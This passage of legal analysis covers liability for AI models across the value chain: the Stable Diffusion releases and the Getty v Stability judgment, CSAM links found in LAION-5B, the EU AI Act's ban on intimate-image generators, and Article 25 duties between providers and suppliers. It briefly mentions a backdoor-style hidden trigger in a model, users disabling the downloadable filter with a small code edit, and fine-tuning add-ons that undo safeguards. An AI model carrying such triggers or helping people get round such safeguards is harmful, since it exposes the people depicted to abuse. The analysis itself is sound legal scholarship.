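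The publisher of the model would reply that it had only made technology public, as Google had with the technology behind LaMDA. That comparison is not very convincing, because Conway was discussing a company that uses similar technology, whereas version B contains the publisher's own parameters. The copied drug label was information that came with the pills, while a model's parameters are more like the active ingredient. The publisher has a better argument if it gave the model away, since the Restatement's definition of a product refers to commercial distribution. It would also probably not be liable under the rule on substantial participation unless it had helped this particular integrator.

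### Can a general-purpose model be defective in itself?

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues for applying the law on components and raw materials to AI. It draws on courts' experience with products that pass through several companies' hands to suggest that judges consider each company's relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen specific uses and risks, and how much each company contributed to the harm. Judges could do this without new legislation. The approach also avoids making either the model's developer or the integrator liable for everything.

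The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A brake that doesn't stop the car is defective, but it is much less clear what a model should do when it writes novels, tutors children and assesses symptoms. Under the 1998 Restatement, a court judges a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which Hyperdimensional describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability. (Courts in some states, including Florida, still ask what an ordinary consumer would expect.) But a model's risks and usefulness depend on how it is used, which the integrator chooses. For example, the human-like manner that Garcia complained about is dangerous to a lonely teenager but useful to a novelist drafting dialogue.

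A developer might therefore compare its model to a raw material. According to the Restatement's commentary, a basic material such as sand cannot have a defective design, and the company that uses it unwisely is at fault. But the supplier is still liable if the sand is contaminated, and some faults in models are like contamination. A hidden trigger that makes a model give false answers, for example, is a defect in almost any use.

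The comparison with sand also has limits because nobody designs sand, whereas developers decide how a model responds to distress, how readily it admits uncertainty and whether it will claim to be human. A plaintiff can ask whether a different choice would have made the model safer without making it much less useful, and comparing it with another version of the same model may answer that question. Advertising matters here, as it does for foreseeability, because a court can reasonably judge a model promoted for healthcare by how well it handles medical questions.

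Commentators also disagree about whether strict liability is desirable at all. Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, thinks it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are real but hard for courts to see. A contributor to Lawfare argues that the scale of the harm AI can cause justifies treating it as a product. McGinnis's concern is weaker where the court weighs a design's benefits before calling it defective, although judges could still underestimate benefits spread thinly over millions of people.

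The triage patient would have a weak case if they could show only that a general-purpose model had given one wrong answer. Their case would be much stronger if the developer had promoted the model to hospitals, its tests had shown that the model often missed unusual heart attacks, and a practical change to its training would have fixed the problem.

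## Stable Diffusion: responsibility for an open-weight model after its release

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot correct copies people have already downloaded. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, is the best-documented example of the problems that can follow. Several organisations helped make it, different ones released different versions, and some people soon used it to make sexual images of real people and of children.

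### Who made it and who released it

Much of what we know about the model's origins comes from the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a London case about the use of Getty's photographs in training. The chain began with LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, which published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. It lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images with their captions. It doesn't contain the images, so anyone training a model on it has to download them first.

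CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, had developed the method behind the model, and Patrick Esser of the company Runway also worked on it. Stability AI, a British start-up, let Robin Rombach and another CompVis researcher train the model on servers it rented from Amazon. CompVis then put the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, two websites where developers share their work. Stability also ran the model on its service DreamStudio for people who didn't want to download anything.

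In the table, "responsible" means only that Stability was responsible for the release. It doesn't mean that the release broke the law.

| Version | Date | Released by | Stability's position in the Getty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4, for download | August 2022 | CompVis | No direct liability |
| 1.1 to 1.4, as a hosted service | From August 2022 | Stability | Responsible |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | Getty dropped this version from its claim |
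| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Stability | Responsible |
| XL versions | 2023 | Stability | Responsible |
| 1.6, hosted only | November 2023 | Stability | Responsible |

Getty argued, with some good evidence, that the first versions were Stability's own product, whichever page they appeared on. Before the launch, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote to a potential backer about "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was now part of "team stability". Stability also announced the release on its website and linked to the downloads.

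Mrs Justice Joanna Smith was not persuaded. She thought collaborators would naturally write "we" and "our", and that a link only showed people where to find the model. CompVis had published the weights on its own pages, under a licence that named Rombach and Esser as copyright owners, and Rombach did not yet work for Stability. Paying for the training did not make Stability directly liable for the release, and commissioning it would not have done so either.

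That rule, which seems generous to companies that fund other people's releases, results largely from how Getty ran its case. Getty had formally given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, and the judge relied on this more than once. A claimant who sued all the collaborators together might do better. In California, the car photography company Evox Productions has sued Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt in one action, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

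Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, asked in a group chat what would happen if someone took the open model "without safety safeguards", made horrible images and posted them as the work of Stable Diffusion. Stability could say that its own service had filters, but the public would see only the name Stable Diffusion. He suggested releasing the academic model under a different name, but the collaborators did not change it.

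### Child abuse images in the training data

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online abuse, found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. He published the findings in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

Thiel worked without viewing the images. He selected entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as very likely unsafe, and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He then searched the dataset for entries similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints only match images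 that investigators have already identified.

The finding does not show which versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on these images, because developers trained each version on selected parts of LAION-5B, sometimes with filters. Thiel also recognised that a model can combine what it has learned from adult pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children. Deleting a few thousand links would therefore not make a model safe. A developer would have to remove much more of the sexual material or exclude pictures of children from the training data.

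Stability had already partly done the first of these. The documentation for versions 1.1 to 1.4 disclosed that the dataset contained adult material. For version 2.0, Stability trained a new model from scratch and used LAION's detector, at a strict setting, to filter out explicit images. The documentation for the XL versions did not describe the training data at all.

After Thiel's report, LAION withdrew its datasets. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version from which it had removed 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. Thiel had also recommended ending distribution of models based on version 1.5, where feasible, unless they had safety measures. Stability replied to the report that it had not released version 1.5 and that its own versions had filters. Hugging Face continued to host 1.5 until Runway deleted it in August 2024, eight months after the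 report. Other users then uploaded copies, including to Hugging Face.

Of the releases, version 1.5 probably did the most harm of this kind, and responsibility for it is the hardest to establish. The High Court called it an "unofficial" version. Stability could point to Runway, Runway to the work of CompVis, and CompVis to the licence.

### Why nobody could recall the copies

The weights of the first versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, small enough for a memory stick. The model runs on a good home computer without an internet connection. According to a Stability press release, people had downloaded it more than 200,000 times by October 2022. Smith found that British downloads of the later versions might number in the millions.

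Deleting the model file from Hugging Face stops further downloads from that page but doesn't affect the copies people already have. The publisher has no list of who has them, so it can't write to them the way a car manufacturer can write to registered owners about faulty brakes. Users can also train the model further on their own pictures and share the result, so parts of the original survive in thousands of derivatives with other names.

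Safeguards are hard to add later for the same reason. A Stability engineer explained at the trial that filters on the company's servers check the user's request and the finished image. The model is only one component of that system, and without the rest it can produce anything. The downloadable version came with an output filter, but users could switch it off with a small change to the code. When Stability filtered the data for version 2.0, people who wanted explicit images stayed with version 1.5.

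LAION had a similar problem. It could correct its list, but it couldn't delete the images that developers had already downloaded from the old one. Removing an image from the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on that image.

### What the licence could do

CompVis released the weights under a CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, one of a family of "responsible AI licences" that allow free use except for listed purposes. Users may modify the model and sell products based on it. Prohibited uses include exploiting or harming minors, harassing or defaming people, spreading provably false information in order to harm others, and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a fine-tuned version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

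Like most open licences, Stable Diffusion's disclaims warranties and liability. Under its terms, users are accountable for the images they make. The licensors also reserve the right to restrict use of the model remotely if someone breaks those terms, but they have no technical means of doing so on an offline computer.

In practice, few people could enforce the restrictions. The first licence listed the copyright owners as Rombach, Esser and unnamed "contributors", and from version 2.0 they were Stability and contributors. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture is not a party to the licence and will usually have no claim under it. The licensors would have to find an anonymous user, prove which model made the picture, and pay for a lawsuit from which they would gain very little. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract,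 which would be hard to enforce against someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms.

The licence restrictions work better against businesses. A company that sells a "nudify" app can be identified and sued for damages. A host such as Hugging Face can also cite a breach of the licence to justify removing a model.

Mostaque wrote in July 2022 that Rombach and Esser wanted to use the Apache licence instead. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, lets anyone use the material for any purpose if they keep the required notices. It disclaims warranties and liability much as OpenRAIL does, so an injured person is no better off under one than the other. But Apache, unlike OpenRAIL, gives the publisher no grounds to object to a harmful use.

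The choice could matter if the publisher is sued. Suppose the base model in version B of the triage assistant came with Stable Diffusion's licence. The integrator would be in breach of the ban on medical advice from its first day of business, and the publisher would say so when the patient sued. But the ban would also be good evidence that the publisher had foreseen medical use, because a list of forbidden uses shows which misuses the publisher expected.

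### What the High Court decided about downloads

Getty claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs during training, but dropped this claim at trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The two remaining claims led to different views of what a publisher is responsible for.

Getty's first claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability had imported it into the country or distributed it there. Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be an intangible file, but it must have contained the photographs at some point, even if only for a moment. An earlier court had held that a memory chip was an infringing copy during the fraction of a second in which it held part of a video game. The claim against Stability failed because Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained the photographs.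 Training had changed the weights, but the result was a set of learned patterns.

Both sides' experts agreed that models like Stable Diffusion can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, usually because the image appeared many times in the training data. Getty did not argue that this had happened to its photographs. A claimant who could show that its own images had been reproduced this way might have a better case.

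Smith also explained that, if she was wrong, each download in the UK would count as importing an infringing copy, but using DreamStudio would not, because its servers were abroad and users received only pictures. Copyright law would then treat the open release more harshly than the hosted service, although Stability had far more control over the service.

That possibility is still open. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026), who add that the web-based version would presumably not infringe even if Getty wins. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.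 The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The second claim concerned watermarks. Getty prints its name across the preview images on its website, and because the training data included many of these, Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted Getty or iStock watermark to its own pictures. Stability argued that the user controls what the model produces. Smith disagreed, because nobody wants a watermark on a picture and users can't know when one will appear. Stability had chosen the training data for version 2.0 onwards and could have filtered out the watermarked images. She held Stability responsible for the watermarks "by whatever access mechanism" people used the model, including downloads.

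Getty won on this claim for a few example images from versions 1 and 2, and Smith called her findings "historic and extremely limited". The findings still weaken the idea that a publisher's responsibility ends when someone downloads the file, because the fault was already in the weights and the user could neither see nor prevent it.

Smith treated deliberate misuse differently. Stability pointed out that Getty's lawyers had accepted that users who prompt the model for child abuse images are the ones who commit the crime. Smith agreed, but said this was "not the full story", since watermarks, unlike pornography or violent images, can appear when the user hasn't asked for them. She didn't have to decide whether the publisher might share responsibility for images that users do ask for, and she had excluded child abuse images from the trial.

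### The EU ban on systems that make intimate or child abuse images

EU legislators later answered part of that question. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which has separate tests for providers and deployers.

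A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if making such material is its intended purpose. A nudify app fails at this point. For a general image generator, the ban applies only if both of these are true:

- The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

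A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected model to make pictures of sofas does not break the rule, even if the model produces an indecent image by accident. The agency may have broken it if an employee gets round a well-protected model's safeguards to undress a colleague in a photograph. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so the rule does not cover a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home. That case falls under criminal law and any civil claims the classmate has under national law.

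The Act normally exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but it makes no such exception here. How much a publisher of open weights must do depends heavily on recital 12, one of the explanatory notes reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Recitals do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. This one lists possible safeguards, and they survive a download to very different degrees:

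| Safeguard in recital 12 | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse | Stays in the weights, though further training can weaken it |
| Checks on prompts, filters on finished images | Works only if the user leaves it switched on |
| Detecting abuse, acting on reports | Needs a provider that can still see or stop the use |
| Usage restrictions | Remain in the licence, with the problems of enforcement described above |

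Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass them without significant technical modification. A filter that users can remove by editing a line or two of code would probably fail that test.

When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, taking account of how it was distributed, "such as open-source releases". This can sensibly be read as not requiring a publisher to retrieve old copies, which would be impossible. The publisher might still have to withdraw the download page, warn users and fix the next version. Nothing in the recital suggests that it may take less care before release because its later options are limited.

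Fine-tuning a model to restore what its publisher removed looks like a significant modification, but hobbyists now share small add-on files that do this in minutes, and a regulator might decide that using one is not significant. Whoever publishes such an add-on could also be a provider if it forms part of a system. The ban covers AI systems, so a publisher of weights alone might argue that it has released only a model. Stable Diffusion's publishers would struggle to argue this because they also supplied the code to run it. It is also unclear how the ban applies to version 1.5, because a provider places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, which Runway did in 2022.

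### Whether responsibility should end with control

A publisher of open weights can reasonably argue that it should not be responsible for what strangers do with them. It cannot see users' requests, suspend their accounts or fix their copies of the model. People who ask a model for abuse images do so deliberately, and retraining a filtered model to produce them takes further deliberate effort. If publishers had to pay for all the resulting harm, universities and small companies would be the first to stop releasing models, and developers would depend even more on the few companies that sell access through an API.

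But lack of control after release is a weak excuse on its own. Manufacturers don't control their products after selling them either, and product liability law exists for that situation. The publisher had complete control until release and chose to give it up. Since it could not correct mistakes later, it had more reason to look for them beforehand. The warnings about Stable Diffusion were specific. Passos had described the likely misuse, and CompVis itself advised against using the weights in products without extra safety mechanisms. Three months later, Stability released a version trained on filtered data, which suggests that filtering had been possible all along.

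It seems fairest to judge a publisher by what it knew and could have done when it released the model. It would then answer for faults caused by its choice of training data, as Stability did for the watermarks, and for misuse that it could have made much harder with reasonable effort. It would not answer for a fine-tuner who set out to undo its safeguards. A court would have to take into account that filtering was cruder in August 2022 than it is now, and that CompVis gave the model away.

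Courts would still have to decide who the publisher was. CompVis put the first versions online, but Stability paid for the computing power, promoted the launch and ran a commercial service on the same model. If only the owner of the download page is responsible, a company can fund a risky model, let a university release it, and build its business on it. Joint liability would deal with this, provided that claimants plead it.

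## Article 25 of the EU AI Act: high-risk systems built from other companies' parts

In the cases so far, judges had to work out after the harm which company was responsible for what. The EU's AI Act settles part of that question in advance. Every high-risk AI system has a "provider" that must ensure it meets the Act's requirements. Article 25 sets out when another company becomes the provider and how much help the provider can demand from its suppliers.

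*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote parts of Article 25 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current wording online as *Article 25*.

| | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the original provider | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access, other assistance | The same, expressly including documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access |
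| Effect of ruling out high-risk use | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |
| Suppliers that need a written agreement | Those supplying AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | Those supplying AI models as well |
| Fines for breaching these duties | Left to member states | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Start date for listed uses, such as hiring and emergency triage (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
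| Start date for AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment makes suppliers' duties more specific and adds a fine, but it also delays the duties by a year or more. The mention of AI models may change less than it seems, because lawyers could already treat a model as a component. It mainly stops model developers from arguing otherwise. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that parliamentary officials wanted the cooperation duties to cover providers of general-purpose models.

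### Three ways to become the provider

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human supervision possible and report serious incidents. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets the requirements, a process called a conformity assessment.

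The integrator is the provider in both versions of the triage example, because it develops the assistant and sells it under its own name. It makes no difference that it rents the model in version A and downloads it in version B. Paragraph 1 of Article 25 deals with companies that start from somebody else's system. Such a company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
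- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that buys the triage assistant and gives it to its clinics under the group's own brand becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the software and however the integrator built it. The Act lets the two companies agree that the integrator will keep carrying out the provider's obligations, so a careful buyer would settle this before rebranding the assistant.

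Substantial modification is harder to judge. In the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduce, it is a change, made once a system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably becomes the provider when its HR department starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.

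Schnurr then considers smaller changes. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off score using a menu that the vendor supplied. Each change could alter who gets a job, but it is unclear whether any of them is substantial. That depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered. A vendor that describes many possible changes in advance has more work to do at the start, but its customers are less likely to become providers by accident.

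In version A of the triage example, a clinic could make a substantial modification by connecting the assistant to its heart monitors, if the integrator hadn't planned for this. In version B, a clinic with its own copy of the model could also do so by retraining the model on its patients' data. In version A, the API provider can also replace the model without asking anyone. If the integrator's assessment doesn't allow for such updates, the integrator may have to repeat it. The integrator might argue that the API provider made the modification and is now the provider of the triage assistant. That argument seems weak, since the API provider changed only its own model and may not know that the assistant exists.

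Dangerous changes can also happen without anyone making a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another's uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor retrains its software on more recent patients, as its assessment said it would, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm software now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested, so it may warn staff too late. Neither system gets a new provider, and the Act doesn't assign one to the combination.

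For general-purpose AI, the most important way a company can become the provider is by changing the system's purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose system through an API to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider because it has put the system to a high-risk use, even though it hasn't modified the system technically.

A clinic could become a provider this way without buying a triage product. Telling its nurses to ask an ordinary chatbot which patients should go first would probably change the chatbot's purpose, while having them use it only to summarise notes probably would not. Schnurr finds similar borderline cases in HR staff who use a general assistant to compare candidates and teachers who use one to write model answers for marking exams. A low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers,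 with duties they could not realistically fulfil.

The third route fits AI agents even worse. An agent with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applications as part of a larger task, even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment. Schnurr points out that a rule about changing a system's purpose works poorly when the effective purpose comes from what the system does on its own.

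### What the original provider owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for that system. Under paragraph 2, it must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties apply only as far as the new provider needs the help to comply, and the original provider may protect its trade secrets.

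If paragraph 2 applied to the API provider in version A, the provider would have to tell the integrator about any tests in which the model missed unusual heart attacks. It might also have to keep one version of the model available long enough to test it properly. That would be a large improvement on the standard terms API customers usually get.

Whether paragraph 2 or paragraph 4 applies depends on what the API provider sells, because the third route concerns AI systems. If customers get a general-purpose system with its own filters and tools, the API provider is the original provider and paragraph 2 applies. If they get only a model, the API provider is a supplier and paragraph 4 requires a written agreement. Companies do not always make clear which of the two they sell. The publisher in version B released only model weights, so it would normally come under paragraph 4.

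### The exit from paragraph 2

The original provider owes no cooperation under paragraph 2 if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the rule that the original provider no longer counts as the system's provider. But the rest of the sentence containing the exception suggests that legislators meant to remove only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents.

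A supplier could meet this condition by adding one sentence to its standard terms, and still collect fees from customers who ignore it. Some suppliers already restrict such uses for their own reasons. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, bans using the model for medical advice, and API usage policies often contain restrictions too. If all the leading suppliers ruled out high-risk uses, paragraph 2 would barely help the companies it should help most.

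The triage integrator would still have all the provider's duties. It could drop the product, or build it in breach of its supplier's terms and without the supplier's documents. If it built the product, it would have a strong reason to hide the clinics from the supplier, which is the opposite of what Article 25 is for. It might also fail its conformity assessment because it could not explain how the model was tested.

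Letting suppliers opt out is still defensible. A company that has never tested its model on medical questions has little useful evidence to hand over. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), warns that suppliers may keep their products out of high-risk fields altogether if their duties are uncertain or excessive. Medicine is one of those fields, and AI could do a lot of good there. Suppliers can attract hospitals' business by offering the documents that their competitors refuse to provide.

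Much will depend on the word "clearly". A usage policy that allows medical use if a doctor reviews the results does not rule out that use. An exclusion in the small print should not be enough either when the supplier's sales staff are trying to sell to hospitals. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include what the provider says in its advertising and sales materials, so a regulator would have good grounds to read the terms alongside those materials.

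Paragraph 2 exempts suppliers that rule out high-risk use. Paragraph 4 has no equivalent, although its list of suppliers begins with companies that supply an AI system. On the wording alone, an API provider exempt under paragraph 2 may still need a written agreement with the integrator. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use under paragraph 4 too, unless they have a contract concerning the high-risk system and their marketing or other circumstances show that they knew of the use and accepted it. Paragraph 4 would then still cover a supplier that publicly forbids medical use but privately sells to triage companies. It would be lenient toward suppliers that avoid finding out how their customers use their services, and Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of AI services make few checks on this.

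### The written agreement with every supplier

Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. In version A, this requirement covers at least the API provider. In version B, it covers the cloud host and probably the two hospitals that sold their records.

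The Act doesn't list what each supplier must disclose. Schnurr suggests what suppliers might share for each of the provider's duties. The last column of the table applies these suggestions to the triage assistant.

| Provider's duty | What suppliers might share | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known risks, safety measures, scope of testing | Whether the developer tested medical questions |
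| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and quality of data, gaps, results of bias tests | Whether the hospital records contain enough unusual heart attacks |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to relevant ones | What the rented model received and returned on the night in question |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Performance, conditions that make it worse, vulnerabilities | Whether short or misspelt notes lead to worse answers |
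| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Updates and newly discovered risks | Warning before the API provider changes the model |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Incidents in other products that use the same part | News that another company's assistant made the same mistake |

Article 73 requires the integrator, as the system's provider, to investigate a serious incident, but it does not require suppliers to help. If a patient dies and the API supplier refuses to search its logs, the integrator has to rely on what the two companies agreed under Article 25(4).

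According to Schnurr, a request to a supplier must concern something that the provider of the high-risk system needs for a specific obligation, and the provider can fairly ask for more when a part has more influence on the system's risks. The API supplier would therefore owe much more information than the company that rents out the servers. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party. But paragraph 4 makes suppliers answerable to the provider, so sending the information to a regulator instead would need support from official guidance.

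Paragraph 4 requires both sides to make the agreement, so a small integrator that cannot get a large API provider to negotiate may also be in breach. The new fines should still help the integrator, because until July 2026 EU law set no fine for an API provider that ignored a request to negotiate.

### Open-source parts

Paragraph 4 exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The volunteers who write a software library used in the triage assistant therefore do not need an agreement with the integrator. This makes sense, because they would otherwise have to sign thousands of agreements for no payment, and many would stop publishing their work.

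General-purpose AI models fall outside the exemption even when the publisher gives them away. The likely reason is that the model determines most of what the triage assistant does, and the integrator can't discover its weaknesses just by reading the code, as it might with a small library. The publisher of the weights also knows much more about how it trained and tested the model than anyone downstream. (General-purpose models have separate documentation rules as well.)

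In version B the integrator therefore needs a written agreement with a publisher that may not know it exists. The licence is in writing, but an ordinary open licence doesn't cover failure modes or access for testing. A publisher could attach to each release a standard document covering what most high-risk providers need. For anything more specific, the integrator would have to find someone at the publisher willing to reply.

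### When there is no contract

Schnurr wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. The written agreement works best in a short chain where each company knows the others, and Schnurr describes several common arrangements in which it works badly.

In the first, the provider uses a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and has a contract with that company but not with the model's developer. It might also fine-tune the model on data from a specialist supplier and connect it to a database that changes every day. The documents the provider received at the start could soon be out of date.

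In the second, an AI agent calls other companies' web services while it is running, such as a search engine to look up a drug interaction. The result can change what the agent recommends, but the search company doesn't know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Nobody can sign an agreement about a connection that the software makes mid-task. The open-source exception probably doesn't apply, because a free service rarely comes with an open-source licence.

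Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider. Each supplier could deal with the provider directly, as the wording of paragraph 4 suggests. Or the information could pass along the existing contracts, from the model's developer to the cloud company and then to the provider. Schnurr prefers the second, partly because recital 88 refers to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and recommends that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under paragraph 4.

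This would work sensibly for the search engine, which cannot be expected to support every agent that queries it. It would work less well for the model behind the cloud service. The developer, which knows most about the model, would owe the provider nothing under paragraph 4. The cloud company would owe the provider information that the cloud company may not have and could get only if its own contract required the developer to supply it. Schnurr recognises that paragraph 4 largely does not address contracts further up the chain and asks for guidance on them.

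The recommendation would also weaken the rule on open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model accepts a general licence, which is difficult to treat as a contract about a particular triage assistant. Publishers would then usually have no duties under paragraph 4, even though legislators deliberately excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception. Schnurr wrote in June 2026, before the amendment became law. Paragraph 4 now names AI models and carries a fine, so a court may be less willing to read it so narrowly.

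Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the research series, although the conclusions are Schnurr's own. Letting suppliers rule out high-risk use would suit large technology companies, but not all of them would benefit from passing information from contract to contract, which would give cloud companies such as Microsoft more work.

Schnurr also recommends that agreements specify what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information, and that they allow information to pass back up the chain. A clinic's report of a missed heart attack could then reach the model's developer, which might warn other customers. Schnurr accepts that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most. By then the companies may be preparing to sue each other, and their lawyers will tell them to say as little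 as possible.

### The clinic's duties under Article 26

As the deployer, the clinic has its own duties under Article 26, whether or not the provider has met its obligations. It must use the assistant according to its instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise it. If the clinic controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the assistant's purpose. It must monitor how the assistant works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell patients that it uses the assistant to help make decisions about them.

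If the clinic has reason to think the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the clinic must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The clinic must also report serious incidents. These reports may be the integrator's only way of learning that the assistant has missed a heart attack, since the integrator never sees the patient.

Supervision has to work in practice. A nurse who is allowed to overrule the assistant but has forty people waiting and thirty seconds for each is unlikely to do so. The clinic could then be in breach even if the integrator had built and documented the product well. However, Article 26 does not require the clinic to examine the model or find out who trained it. That remains the provider's job, and the clinic could do it only with the provider's documents and considerable expertise.

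### Start dates, fines and guidance

Emergency triage is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the rules for the triage assistant should apply from 2 December 2027. If the assistant is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it also falls into the group of systems whose rules apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment requires the provider of such a system to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices but doesn't expressly state which date applies, so the integrator would be wise to prepare for the earlier one. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 25, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

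If the integrator lawfully puts the assistant on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little. The integrator can do that in version B because it can freeze its model. In version A, an update by the API provider might count as a significant change and end the integrator's exemption.

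The amendment added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to those that carry fines under Article 99 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two. A triage start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for having no written agreement, while a large API provider could be fined hundreds of millions of euros.

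The new fine may not apply to every supplier. It covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines both in terms of companies that supply or use AI systems, provide general-purpose models, or make products containing AI. A company that sells only data or server space does not obviously fit either definition, although paragraph 4 requires it to make an agreement. Member states could still set their own penalties for such companies.

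National authorities would normally supervise the triage integrator. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions such as medical devices. National authorities therefore supervise most products built on other companies' models, and will have to obtain evidence from developers in other countries.

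Companies have little official help in writing the agreements. The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for paragraph 4, and the amendment requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate planned guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published final versions of these guidelines or the model terms by early December 2026. In June it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

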